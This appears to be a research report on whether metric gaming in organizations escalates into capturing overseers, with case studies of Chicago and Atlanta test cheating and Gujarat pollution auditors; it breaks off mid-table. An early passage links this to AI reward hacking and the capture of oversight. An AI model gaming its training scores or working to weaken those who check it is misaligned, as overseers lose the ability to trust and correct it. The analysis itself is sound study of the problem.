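# Whether metric gaming in human organizations escalates into power acquisition

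## What metric gaming is and what would count as gaining power

Metric gaming means raising a measured score in ways that do not serve the purpose behind the score. In English family medicine, for example, the government set a target that doctors should see patients within 48 hours, and in many places local health bodies responded by refusing to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. No recorded wait exceeded the target, but patients who wanted a later appointment had to call back closer to the day. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that a voter raised this with Tony Blair during the 2005 election campaign and apparently left him stumped.

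Gaming at this level is an annoyance, but the larger question is whether people who learn to raise a number without doing the work go on to gain control over the auditors, budgets, courts or rules that could expose them. The answer also matters to people who train AI systems on imperfect scores, because those systems game their scores too, which researchers call reward hacking.

The best-known statement of the basic problem is Campbell's law, named after Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to test whether social programmes work. He wrote in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), first presented in 1974, that the more heavily officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely the number is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

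So the number can go bad, and the work behind the number can go bad as well. Campbell's police example has both. Some American police departments faced pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could leave a complaint off the books until they had solved it, which spoils the number. They could also do deals. A burglar caught in the act might get a lighter sentence the more old burglaries he confessed to, and Jerome Skolnick, whose research Campbell was drawing on, believed that many of these burglars were confessing to crimes they hadn't committed. That spoils the justice. It's worth being clear about what this story lacks, though. The police spent influence over sentencing that they already had, and nothing in Campbell's account has them acquiring more. (He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.)

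In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart made a related claim, now called Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (as worded in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) distinguishes this from Campbell's law, though the two are often treated as the same. Goodhart described how an inference about a system breaks down when the rules change, whereas Campbell described people who try to exploit the measure. Campbell's law is the relevant one here because escalation, if it happens, is something people do.

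Both laws are consistent with a measure doing real good while some of the people under it cheat. English hospital waits fell "sharply and steadily" under a regime of targets and sackings, according to a 2013 study by Nicholas Timmins that appears in *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*. That piece comes from the London School of Economics, Bevan's own university, which was advertising his research.

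### Why a reward for one task damages another

Economists treat gaming as part of the principal-agent problem, in which a principal wants work done and the agent who does it knows more about how it is done. A hospital board, for example, can't sit in on every consultation, so it rewards or punishes doctors for something it can see, which leaves them room to do as they like in everything else.

Older models gave the agent a single task, and the main difficulty was that tying pay to results exposed the employee to risks he couldn't control. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the agent several tasks that compete for the same attention. Suppose a teacher has ten spare hours a week, which she can spend drilling basic skills, which the test measures, or getting quiet children to argue a point out loud, which it doesn't. If her pay depends on test scores,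 she earns more for every hour she moves from discussion to drill. She needn't be dishonest or lazy to do this, and she may even be working harder than before.

The case for rewarding any one activity weakens as the competing activities get harder to measure, and at the extreme the best contract is a flat salary. That can be true even when the principal has a good, objective measure of the activity and the agent responds strongly to money. This helps explain why most ordinary jobs have far weaker incentives than one-task models predict. Economists call rewards that rise steeply with the measured score "high-powered incentives", and these are more common in markets than inside firms. A magazine, for example, may pay a freelancer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage.

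British ambulance services show how a task without a target can be neglected. *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, in Public Finance, reports that they had no target for "green" patients, those in no immediate need, and that many of these patients got poor service and sometimes waited several hours.

Some of this applies to gaining power. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that their model also covers agents who change the measure by doing something the principal never wanted, such as manipulating accounting figures. By the same logic, pressuring an auditor is another way to raise the score, and a steep reward will draw agents' attention to it. Besides softening the reward, the principal can forbid certain activities, for example with a rule that managers may not pick their own auditor.

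But the agent in this model chooses once, and the way effort turns into a score stays fixed. Escalation takes several rounds, and what an agent wins in one year changes who checks him in the next. (A formal model of when weakening an overseer pays comes up later, with the Colombian army.)

### Six steps from a gamed score to control

An overseer is anyone who checks the agent's reported score, such as an auditor, regulator, court, statistician or inspector. Capture means getting an overseer to serve the party it is supposed to check. The following example shows how gaming could grow at a hypothetical hospital whose managers lose their jobs if the average wait exceeds three months.

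1. Exploiting the measure: the managers take quick, simple cases first, and the average falls while the hardest cases wait.
2. Falsifying the measure: a clerk changes the dates on which patients joined the list.
3. Silencing colleagues: a nurse notices the dates, and her manager moves her to permanent nights.
4. Capturing the auditor: the hospital offers the auditor a consultancy contract, and he stops pulling files.
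5. Gaining control of budgets: the chief executive gets a seat on the regional board that funds the audit office.
6. Changing the rules: she persuades the ministry to stop counting anyone who has had a first phone call.

Real cases of exploiting and falsifying are easy to find. The historian Jerry Muller describes surgeons who refuse difficult patients to protect their published results, and police officers who record major offences as misdemeanours so as not to hurt their chances of promotion. In 1989 a school in Greenville, South Carolina caught a geography teacher trying to improve her own rating by giving her students the answers to a statewide test.

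Escalation, in the strict sense, means moving from gaming a score to acting on the overseers, budgets or rules behind it. Silencing the nurse is a borderline case, because nobody appointed her to check anything but auditors depend heavily on people like her.

The list runs roughly from less control to more, but the steps can happen in a different order. An official can change the rules first, with little effort, by negotiating an easy target before there is any score to fake. Bevan and Hood cite a claim that gaming in the target-setting process had left a number of the Labour government's post-1998 public spending targets fairly undemanding.

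Overseers can also benefit from gaming. A minister who has promised shorter waits wants good figures as much as the hospital does, and Bevan and Hood note that the people who set targets have incentives to cheat too. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, gave a reason: a government that has committed itself in advance to the success of a reform "cannot tolerate learning of failure". An inspector under such a government may ignore gaming even though no one has captured him. This makes cases of capture hard to count, because from outside, a captured overseer looks much like one who is merely unwilling to find gaming.

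### Three things "gaming escalates" can mean

People who say that gaming escalates could have quite different things in mind.

They may mean that the same people go from gaming metrics to gaining power. A manager who fudges a list has something to hide, which gives him a reason to act against the nurse, and then he has more to hide. A researcher could support this claim by following individuals for years and finding that they gamed first and moved against overseers later, and that colleagues of the same rank who hadn't gamed made fewer such moves. Bevan and Hood describe something close to the start of this process. They expect a kind of Gresham's law (bad money drives out good), in which honest staff see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and start to game. This would explain why people begin gaming, but not why they would go on to seek power.

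Or they may mean that the same incentive rewards both minor gaming and attempts to gain power, even if no individual moves from one to the other. A clerk alters dates and a chief executive lobbies the ministry because both their jobs depend on the same number. To test this, one would change the reward but keep the same people and checks. Britain came close to doing this. From 2001 the English health department published an annual star rating for each health care organization, with sackings and public shaming for poor ratings, while Scotland and Wales attached no direct rewards or sanctions to their assessments. Bevan and Hood treat the contrast as a natural experiment on the effects of star ratings. Testing for escalation would require counting moves against inspectors in each country as well as comparing waiting times.

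A third factor could also produce both metric gaming and power acquisition. A chief executive who already dominates her board can manipulate the figures and remove an auditor, and she might have removed him even if she had no figures to protect. Weak checks would have a similar effect because they make both easier. Useful evidence would include how much control the person had when the metric was introduced, and whether similar people in organizations without metrics gain as much power.

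Campbell's comparison of two Chicago statistics slightly favours incentives over weak checks as an explanation for metric gaming. The city's vote counts had elaborate safeguards and its census had very few, yet people distrusted the votes and trusted the census, rightly in his view. His explanation was that jobs, money and power depended on the votes, whereas until shortly before he wrote, nobody had used the local census figures for political decisions. The comparison covers only one city, however, and Chicago may well have built the safeguards because people were already cheating.

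One intervention would distinguish the three claims fairly well, at least on paper. Suppose a ministry introduces appointment records that nobody can alter or exploit, and changes nothing else. If the same people go from petty gaming to acquiring power, moves against auditors should decline over the following years, because fewer managers would start gaming and fewer would have anything to hide. If the incentive is responsible, such moves might increase, because managers would still need the number but would have lost the easy way of getting it. If prior power is responsible, there should be little change. Eliminating petty gaming is therefore a good precaution under the first claim, but possibly counterproductive under the second.

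The claims can also be true together, in different proportions in different places. No research design can fully overcome one limit of the evidence. When reported figures meet the target, central government can't tell whether the success is real, came from neglecting other work, defeated the target's purpose, or was fabricated. Bevan and Hood make this point about ordinary gaming. Capture makes the problem worse, because an auditor who serves the hospital will report that all is well. Historians and courts disproportionately see the cases where someone's control over the overseers failed.

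### Power for what, and power by what route

In this report, an agent gains power when he ends up with more control over overseers, budgets or rules than he had before, regardless of whether he sought it or why.

An agent uses power defensively when it acts on an overseer only to protect a gamed score. Campbell expected plenty of this, and in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* he warned his fellow evaluators that administrators could sabotage an evaluation and would try to if their careers were at stake. Power-seeking is open-ended when the agent gains resources or control for use beyond any particular score. The difference shows in what the agent does once the score is safe. If the hospital's chief executive gets the auditor replaced and then goes back to running her hospital, she was acting defensively. If she uses the friendly new auditor to help her take over the hospital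 next door, her power-seeking has become open-ended, even if it began as defence.

The test doesn't always separate the two aims, because the same act can serve both. An obliging auditor is useful for many purposes, and the agent may not know in advance which aim the auditor will serve. Defensive power can also be large, since the control a cover-up requires depends on how much there is to hide and how many people could expose it.

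The other distinction is between power that an agent seeks as a means and power that it gains as a by-product. The rewards for good scores in English public services went well beyond money and praise. Bevan and Hood list renewed tenure for managers, budgets that followed measured performance ("best to best"), and more freedom from detailed control for high performers ("earned autonomy"). Each of these is a form of power, and a manager could gain all of them by gaming a waiting list, without seeking power over anyone. Similarly, one of Muller's police officers who downgrades crimes to win promotion may then command the people who record crimes.

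Evidence that someone sought power as a means would include signs that he wanted the control itself, such as lobbying for the post, accepting less money to get it, or using it on his overseers soon after he got it. A promotion based on a false score shows none of this. But earned autonomy makes the by-product case less reassuring, because it loosens controls on the managers whose numbers look best, and some of those numbers look best because of gaming. Even a manager who only wanted his bonus will face less scrutiny next year, when he has another score to meet.

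## Test cheating in Chicago and Atlanta schools

When American school districts began to reward and punish schools based on pupils' multiple-choice test scores, staff could easily falsify the results. Pupils marked their answer sheets in pencil, and the school kept the sheets until they were sent for scoring. In both Chicago and Atlanta, staff changed pupils' answers before sending the sheets off. The cheating in Chicago seems to have been mostly the work of individual teachers, but in Atlanta senior officials punished people who reported it, and the district gave false data to the state.

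### How two economists found cheating in Chicago

Every May, Chicago pupils in third to eighth grade (roughly ages eight to fourteen) sat the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. Until 1996, parents and teachers mostly used the scores to follow a child's progress. Then a new schools chief, Paul Vallas, attached consequences to them. A school went on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. If it failed to improve, the district could close it and dismiss or reassign the staff. Pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade also had to reach a minimum score or repeat the year.

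The economists Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. They had no confessions and never saw the answer sheets, so they couldn't check for erasures. Instead, they looked for two signs of cheating in a record of every answer that every pupil gave between 1993 and 2000.

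One sign is a jump in scores that vanishes the next year. A child whose teacher filled in the right answers hasn't learned anything, so the gain should disappear once the child has an honest teacher. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain against all other classes in the same subject, grade and year, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then followed the same pupils into the next year and ranked their gain again. The measure is:

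SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class in the middle of the ranking both times gets 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5. A class that ranks at 0.95 this year and whose pupils rank at 0.10 the next gets 0.90 + 0.81, or about 1.7. A gifted teacher's class might also reach 0.95, but if her pupils then make ordinary progress and rank at 0.50, the total is about 1.15.

The other sign is an unusual pattern of answers within a class. A teacher in a hurry will correct the same run of questions on many pupils' sheets, which leaves a block of identical answers. Jacob and Levitt estimated how likely each pupil was to pick each answer, given the child's background and test scores, and searched each class for the block least likely to have arisen by chance. They also checked whether pupils in the class agreed too much across the whole test, whether the agreement was far stronger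 on some questions than on others, and whether pupils missed easy questions while getting hard ones right. They ranked each class on all four measures and added up the squares of the ranks.

Odd answer patterns and a jump in scores followed by a fall can each occur without cheating, so Jacob and Levitt looked for classes with both. Across most classes, the oddness of the answers had little relation to whether scores jumped and then fell. Among the classes with the oddest answers, the share with a large jump and fall rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt extended the nearly flat trend among the ordinary classes to the odd ones, and used the number of classes above it as their estimate of cheating. They estimated cheating in 1.1 to 2.1 per cent of classes on any one test, depending on the cut-offs, and in 3.4 to 5.6 per cent on at least one of the four tests.

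This assumes that the trend would have stayed nearly flat if no one had cheated, which nobody can check directly. But the supporting evidence is good. When Jacob and Levitt randomly shuffled pupils into imaginary classes, the method found no cheating. A class that seemed to cheat on three tests was about 50 times as likely as a clean class to seem to cheat on the fourth.

If anything, the estimate is low. When Jacob and Levitt simulated cheating by correcting three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, their method caught it only 4 per cent of the time. They also left out teachers who only filled in blank answers at the end of a test, a practice that appears to have been common.

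### What higher stakes did, and what a retest confirmed

Cheating rose after 1996 in the low-achieving classes that the new rules hurt most. In classes one standard deviation below average in past achievement, one of the two policies added about 0.65 percentage points to the cheating rate and the other about 0.43, against an overall rate of 1.1 per cent on the strictest definition. (The article's text attributes the larger increase to the rule on repeating a year, but its regression coefficients imply that probation did more, and The Chicago Reporter attributes the rise to probation alone.) Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change. The district closed no elementary schools under the probation rule in these years, so the threat of closure seems to have been enough to encourage cheating.

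Teachers also cheated more when they had more opportunity. Those who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50 per cent more likely to cheat. Classes that mixed two grades were 65 per cent less likely to show cheating, presumably because each grade took a different test and a teacher would have needed two sets of answers.

Arne Duncan, who was running the Chicago schools by 2002, had read the research and invited the economists to help choose which classes the district should test again. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes the resulting trial of their method. Three to four weeks after the spring test, district staff gave a different version of it to 117 classes. The economists suspected cheating in 76 of these, four of them only because of anonymous tips. The other 41 were for comparison: 17 had made large gains without suspicious answers, and 24 were chosen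 at random.

The results below are for reading, in points on a scale where a typical pupil gains about 15 a year.

| Type of class | Classes | Gain from 2001 to the 2002 test | Change on the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 39 | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers, ordinary gains | 20 | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Anonymous tip | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 |
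| Random (reading and maths together) | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

The most suspicious classes lost more than a year's worth of progress in under a month. Scores in the comparison classes hardly changed, though they should also have fallen if pupils were trying less hard on a test that didn't count. The maths results were similar but less clear, with the most suspicious classes losing 10.7 points and the unsuspicious high scorers losing 3.3.

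### What the Chicago teachers could not reach

For about two weeks a year, Chicago school staff had a lot of freedom in how they handled the tests. The tests arrived at the school a week or two early. After students took them, teachers or administrators "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, so a teacher with a pile of sheets and an eraser would not have seemed odd.

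But at the end of the week the answer sheets went to the district's central office. A teacher couldn't get at the stored answers from earlier years that exposed the cheating. She also couldn't interfere with a retest, because trained staff from the district's accountability office gave it and closely guarded the answer sheets.

Until 2002, a Chicago teacher who cheated had little reason to try to gain control over the district's oversight, because the district almost never punished cheating. It had been retesting about 100 classes a year for quality control, but Jacob and Levitt knew of only one occasion in ten years when it disciplined anyone for cheating on the test.

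When the checks became more serious, principals at schools with many suspect classes objected, and the district responded by limiting how many classes it retested in any one school. In a few cases, principals and parents refused the retests. This counts as an attempt to influence an overseer, though a small and open one, and it partly worked. The retests also pointed to organized cheating at two schools, probably by administrators, though most cases looked like the work of teachers. The district then investigated 29 classrooms and began disciplinary action against a number of teachers, principals and other staff.

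The Chicago study is strong evidence about how common cheating was, but much weaker evidence that it didn't escalate to silencing witnesses. The study's method relies on answer sheets, which wouldn't show whether a principal had threatened a teacher who complained.

### Atlanta's targets

Unlike Chicago's evidence, Atlanta's comes from more than 2,100 interviews and 800,000 documents, and it includes a great deal about who threatened whom. In August 2010 Georgia's governor, Sonny Perdue, appointed three special investigators to examine the city's results on the state's Criterion-Referenced Competency Test. They reported to his successor, Nathan Deal, on 30 June 2011.

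Wilson, Bowers and Hyde, in *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. Test data had already raised suspicions about most of those schools, so the result can't be used to estimate how common cheating was across the city. They named 178 educators, including 38 principals, and 82 of the 178 confessed. The principals either took part or should have known, according to the Office of Governor Nathan Deal's *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (2011), so some of them may never have touched an answer sheet.

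The pressure came from annual targets that Beverly Hall, who became superintendent in 1999, set for every school and grade, based mainly on the previous year's test results. If 60 per cent of last year's fourth-graders had met the standard in maths, this year's might have to reach 63 per cent, even though they were different children.

If a school met 70 per cent of its targets, everyone who worked there, including bus drivers, received a bonus of between $50 and $2,000. At a compulsory annual gathering in the Georgia Dome, a sports stadium, staff from the schools that qualified sat on the floor, and staff from the other schools sat high in the stands. Hall received tens of thousands of dollars over the years because of the scores.

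The investigators thought the money did little to cause the cheating and fear did much more. Hall said she would replace any principal who missed targets for three years, and she replaced 90 per cent of principals during her tenure. She met them in groups of ten or twelve, in a room with graphs of their scores on the walls, and asked each one whether the school would meet its targets, and nobody dared to say no. Principals then pressured teachers with bad evaluations and threats of dismissal, and one made a teacher crawl under a table at a staff meeting because the teacher's pupils had low scores.

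Faking scores one year made the next year's target harder to meet. Suppose 60 per cent of pupils can do the maths and the target is 63, so teachers fake three points. If the next target is 66 and the true figure is still 60, they have to fake six. According to Wilson and colleagues, this went on for a decade, with more cheating needed each year. At Parks Middle School, two teachers were changing answers for the principal in 2006, and by 2009 there were at least seven. As cheating grows, more people know about it and might talk, though more cheating isn't the same as more power.

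Staff at Parks also worked around an honest overseer whom they couldn't or didn't capture. The school's testing coordinator, Alfred Kiel, wouldn't allow cheating, so the principal, Christopher Waller, arranged for him to be elsewhere, once by taking him out for a "retirement lunch". One of the teachers who altered the tests photographed Kiel's office first so that he could put everything back in its place. In Waller's first year, the share of eighth-graders who met the maths standard rose from 24 to 86 per cent.

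### Punishing the people who reported it

The investigators found that people who reported cheating often ended up under investigation themselves. Jackie Boyce, a technology specialist, said he saw teachers pointing out answers while he was monitoring the 2009 test at an elementary school. He told the principal twice and wrote it on the daily form that the state required. The form went to the area's executive director, who worked as an assistant superintendent over a quarter of the district's elementary and middle schools. She gave him blank forms and told him to redo his report without mentioning the answers, because the public could ask to see the forms. When he later passed on a complaint from pupils, she accused him of coaching the children and put a reprimand in his file.

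Michael Milstead, a middle-school principal, noticed that new pupils arrived with high scores but were several grades behind. He said so at a meeting in 2008. His area director berated him for it and later told him that the district no longer needed him, and he resigned.

In November 2010, during the state investigation, the same director held a meeting at which she handed principals sheets headed "Go to Hell" and told them to write to anyone they resented, including the governor and the investigators. Jimmye Hawkins, an interim principal, described the meeting to a lawyer the district had hired to look into it. Within hours the director came to Hawkins's school for an inspection, and about two weeks later she demoted Hawkins. The director said that the sheets were for stress relief and that she had started on the demotion months earlier, before she knew of any interview. The district gave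 Hawkins her job back only after the local press learned what had happened.

Retaliation of this kind is an escalation from changing answers because it intimidates people. Everyone who hears about Boyce's reprimand learns that they could be punished for filling out a form truthfully. It also makes cheating safer the next year. An area director who has frightened off one monitor has slightly more control over what her superiors and the state will hear, whether or not she thinks of it as power.

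At least one of the examples had nothing to do with test scores. Patrick Crawford, an accountant, reported in April 2010 that $24 million of the district's equipment was missing. The district had earlier raised the value at which it tracked equipment from $250 to $5,000, which took 129,000 items off the books, most of them computers and televisions. Within weeks of the report, he and his two co-authors were on leave, and all three lost their jobs. The district told him it had cut his job to save money. If managers treated an equipment audit the same way as a cheating complaint, targets can't be the whole explanation. At least part of the explanation seems to be that managers could punish people for reporting any kind of bad news, and would have done so even without a test.

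### The district investigates itself

Atlanta had an office for investigating staff misconduct, but it belonged to the district, and the investigators found that it lacked independence and that people had little faith in it. Hall's administration didn't have to win over an outside auditor, as the managers did in the previous section's hypothetical hospital, because its internal investigators already worked for it.

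In December 2005 the Atlanta Federation of Teachers complained to Hall about Waller and Parks, and an anonymous letter followed in January. An investigator, Reginal Dukes, concluded that there had been cheating on the 2006 eighth-grade writing test. According to Wilson and colleagues, Hall and several senior colleagues knew of his findings and took no action against Waller. Hall continued to praise Waller publicly. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution describes Hall and Waller as dependent on each other, since he supplied the high scores she wanted.

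The investigators also found that officials had illegally altered test documents as early as 2006, withheld public records and given false data to a state agency. The governor's outline also lists instances of document destruction. The most serious specific charge is less well established. A former senior official alleged that the head of human resources had ordered staff to destroy every version of a report on cheating at one school, Deerwood Academy, and that the district had punished the official for objecting. The district denied retaliating but paid more than $30,000 to settle the claim. Wilson and colleagues didn't independently investigate the official's charges, but they said other evidence was consistent with those charges.

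When the state questioned the 2009 results, the district investigated and said there was no evidence of cheating. Newsday's *A cheating scandal in Atlanta schools* reports that Perdue called this effort "woefully inadequate" and appointed his own investigators. They complained that the district's leaders interfered by delivering documents slowly and claiming legal exemptions that didn't exist. When the district announced that it would also examine suspicious erasures on the 2010 test, the state's investigators told it to stop because a second inquiry would get in the way of theirs.

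### Hall's denial and the trials

The investigators concluded that Hall "either knew or should have known" about the cheating. The accusation that she should have known is easy to support, because scores don't normally rise by 30 or 40 points in a year, and a newspaper had questioned gains of that size as early as 2001. The accusation that she knew rests on the complaints that reached her and on Dukes's findings.

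Hall rejected both. According to TheBlaze's *Culture of corruption report finds widespread teacher cheating intimidation in Atlanta schools* (2011), her attorney said that she "steadfastly denies" that she knew or should have known of any widespread cheating. The district's general counsel told the investigators that one of her main duties was to give Hall "deniability". Such an arrangement leaves little evidence of what a leader knew, whether or not she is guilty.

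In 2013 a grand jury indicted 35 educators, including Hall, under Georgia's racketeering law. Hall pleaded not guilty and died in March 2015 without standing trial, so the courts never ruled on her guilt. Many of the others took plea deals. In April 2015 a jury convicted 11 of the remaining 12 defendants of racketeering, including three area directors. The judge sentenced each of the directors to seven years in prison, then reduced the sentences to three years about two weeks later. A state appeals court upheld one director's conviction in 2017, and some of the other appeals continued into the 2020s. An earlier jury, in 2013, had acquitted the director from the "Go to Hell" meeting of influencing a witness, so the verdicts support the finding of organized cheating better than they support some of the accounts of retaliation.

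### Why it went further in Atlanta

Rank explains much of the difference between the two cities. A Chicago teacher could alter an answer sheet, but she couldn't reprimand a colleague who saw her do it. In Atlanta the same scores decided a teacher's evaluation, a principal's job and part of the superintendent's pay, so everyone in the chain of command had a reason to want them high, and most of them had authority over somebody who might object. Chicago's principals also had authority over their teachers and faced the threat of probation, so the contrast is clearest at the top of the two districts, where Duncan invited outsiders to look for cheating in Chicago and Hall's administration defended the gains in Atlanta.

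Duncan may have been more honest or more curious than Hall, but he had also inherited the 1996 reforms from Vallas, so bad news about them would probably have hurt him less. Hall had built the target system herself, and it had helped make her national Superintendent of the Year in 2009. Campbell's point about officials who have committed themselves to a reform fits her well. However, this comparison involves only two people, so it is weak evidence.

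The difference in how the two districts handled complaints seems more important. In Chicago, the central office retested a class if someone made a credible accusation about it. In Atlanta, the people who decided what to do about a complaint often stood to lose by it. Boyce's form, for example, went to the official whose schools would look bad if it were true.

Both cities had test data that the cheaters didn't control, so the existence of such data can't explain why the two cases differed. Chicago's central office held the data and chose to use it. In Atlanta, the state, one level above the district, had to do this. It had a testing company scan the answer sheets of every elementary and middle school in Georgia for answers changed from wrong to right. In 52 of Atlanta's 90 schools, more than a fifth of classes had numbers of these changes at least three standard deviations above the state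 average. The same was true of 54 of about 1,800 schools in the rest of Georgia.

The state released these results in February 2010 and sent monitors into some Atlanta schools for that spring's test. At Parks, the share of suspicious classes fell from 89.5 per cent to 4 per cent. Many principals claimed that the publicity had made some children afraid to use their erasers. But the district had moved one principal, who the investigators believed had organized cheating, from a school that now had monitors to one that had none because its record was clean. Suspicious classes fell from 40.7 per cent to 5 per cent at his old school and rose from 3.9 per cent to 19.4 per cent at his new one. This evidence covers only one principal and two schools, but the rise at his new school is hard to explain by children's fear of erasing.

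The outside data didn't keep Atlanta's cheating from growing into retaliation, but it did end the cheating once someone used it. The investigators describe obstruction and false data, but they don't show the district gaining power over the state's testing office, the company that scanned the sheets or the governor. The district suppressed complaints using its existing authority over its own staff, so Atlanta is mainly a case of defensive power, most of which officials already had.

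In the cases of retaliation above, the people who punished others were mostly area directors and head-office staff, while those who changed answers were mostly teachers and principals. This pattern better fits the idea that people responded to the same incentive with whatever powers they had than the idea that individuals started by changing answers and moved on to retaliation. However, nobody did 2,100 interviews in Chicago, as investigators did in Atlanta, so some of the difference between the cities may reflect how hard anyone looked for retaliation.

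### Cheating and open lobbying

Teachers' unions and school districts also try to change testing rules openly, for instance by asking legislators for fewer tests or lower stakes. This is ordinary politics, which opponents can see and answer. People can sincerely believe that a test is bad for children without having a false score to hide.

The two could be connected, since a district with inflated scores has a reason to argue for weaker test security. Doing so to protect those scores would be escalation. Showing this would require evidence that places with more cheating lobbied harder for looser checks, or a document in which someone gave protecting the scores as the reason. Jacob and Levitt didn't look for either, and the Atlanta findings described here include neither.

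The limited evidence about organized teachers in Atlanta points the other way. Their union sent Hall the first complaint about Parks, more than five years before the state's findings. Colorlines' *How Fear and Intimidation Led to Massive Atlanta School Cheating* reports that a teachers' representative named Turner and her members had suspected cheating before the investigators confirmed it. Teachers did much of the cheating, but the pressure to meet targets also fell mainly on them, which gave their union a reason to want the cheating exposed.

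## Pollution auditors in Gujarat paid by the plants they audit

Unlike the Atlanta officials, who punished people for reporting bad news, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat didn't have to punish anyone to hide it. The law required some of them to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution. Because the factories chose and paid their auditors, the auditors usually reported that they were within the limits.

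Gujarat has about 5 per cent of India's people and about 19 per cent of its registered manufacturing output. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, a state regulator, oversees about 20,000 plants. The state's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because the board's own inspections seemed to be failing. An auditor spent about a day at a plant in each of three seasons, measured what came out of its chimneys and drains, and sent a yearly report to the plant and the board.

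The court tried to keep the auditors independent. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify firms that filed false reports. But plants could still shop around for a cheap audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a plant could buy one for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the readings.

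The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry asked the High Court to scrap the audits on the grounds that the board didn't follow them up, even though follow-up would have led to punishment for industry itself. The court refused.

### Readings just below the limit

To find out what the plants emitted, Duflo and colleagues had engineering colleges remeasure the same pollutants at the same points in the plant soon after the auditor's visit. At plants under the old rules, the engineers came unannounced near the end of the two-year study.

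The gap was largest for particulates, the fine dust that comes out of a boiler chimney. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants were over the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but the engineers found that 59 per cent were. The auditors' readings also bunched just below the limit, with 73 per cent of plants between 75 and 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent in the engineers' readings.

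The auditors were making numbers up, since their readings bunched just below the limit and the engineers' readings didn't. Accurate readings could also bunch there if plants spent just enough on filters to pass, or if the government had set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet. (Duflo and colleagues call the latter "regulatory capture", a narrower use of the term than capture of an auditor.) But in either case the engineers' readings would have bunched too.

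An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose 140 rather than 40. Both pass, but Duflo and colleagues suggest that a narrow pass attracts less attention. Some plants were far cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because auditors could write down a narrow pass without any effort, whereas a very low reading would have required proper sampling. So at least some of the auditors didn't know whether the plant was in violation, and weren't covering up a particular offense.

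The particulate figures may not hold exactly for all plants, because they come from a subset that the researchers chose partly to include auditors who were also working under the new rules. Across all pollutants in this subset, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

### When a false report pays

The standard economic model of this problem comes from *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper that led to a journal article in 1986. The model adds a supervisor to the principal and the agent. The supervisor tells the principal how well the agent did the work. In Gujarat, the principal is the board, the agent is the plant and the supervisor is the auditor.

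Tirole's example is an engineer who checks a sample of a worker's pieces for faults. If the engineer earns the same wage whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, and the owner can reward the worker for good pieces. But the worker then wants the engineer to overlook some faults, and may be able to offer him something in return. If they can make this deal secretly, the engineer will report whatever earns the two of them the most, and they can split the proceeds. In the simplest version of the model, his reports become worthless, and the owner would be better off not hiring him.

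The favour is usually something other than money, because a bribe can be used as evidence. A foreman who covers for his workers gets a quieter workshop, and a defence contractor may later hire an official who went easy on it. In Gujarat, however, the payment didn't have to be secret, because the law required the plant to pay the auditor. An auditor who wanted to work there again could guess what the plant wanted in the report. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to include a supervisor who takes payment to stop monitoring altogether, which is close to what an auditor who took no readings was doing.

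When the agent gains more from a false report than the supervisor loses by lying, both benefit from colluding if the agent pays the supervisor an amount between that gain and that loss.

Suppose that a truthful report would cost a plant 20,000 rupees in expected penalties. The auditor has several plants and will lie for all of them or none. Lying carries a small risk that he loses his certification, which costs him 1,000 rupees per plant on average. But telling the truth loses him the plant's business, which is worth 5,000 in profit. He is therefore 4,000 rupees better off lying, before anyone has offered him a bribe. (This leaves out what he saves by not taking samples, which makes lying even more attractive.)

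### What the experiment changed

The board worked with the economists to test new rules in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the 473 plants in the sample to the new rules for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

The new rules had four parts:

- **Random assignment:** the researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to use that auditor.
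- **Central payment:** the auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- **Back-checks:** engineers measured a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings again. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would check.
- **Accuracy pay:** in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

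In the example, suppose back-checks raise the auditor's expected loss from 1,000 to 8,000 rupees per plant. Suppose also that lying about every plant drops him from the most accurate half of auditors to the least accurate quarter, which costs him 17,500 rupees per audit under the experiment's actual pay scale.

| Rules | Auditor's loss from lying | Plant's gain | Does collusion pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
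| Plant chooses and pays | 1,000 − 5,000 = −4,000 | 20,000 | Yes, even without a bribe |
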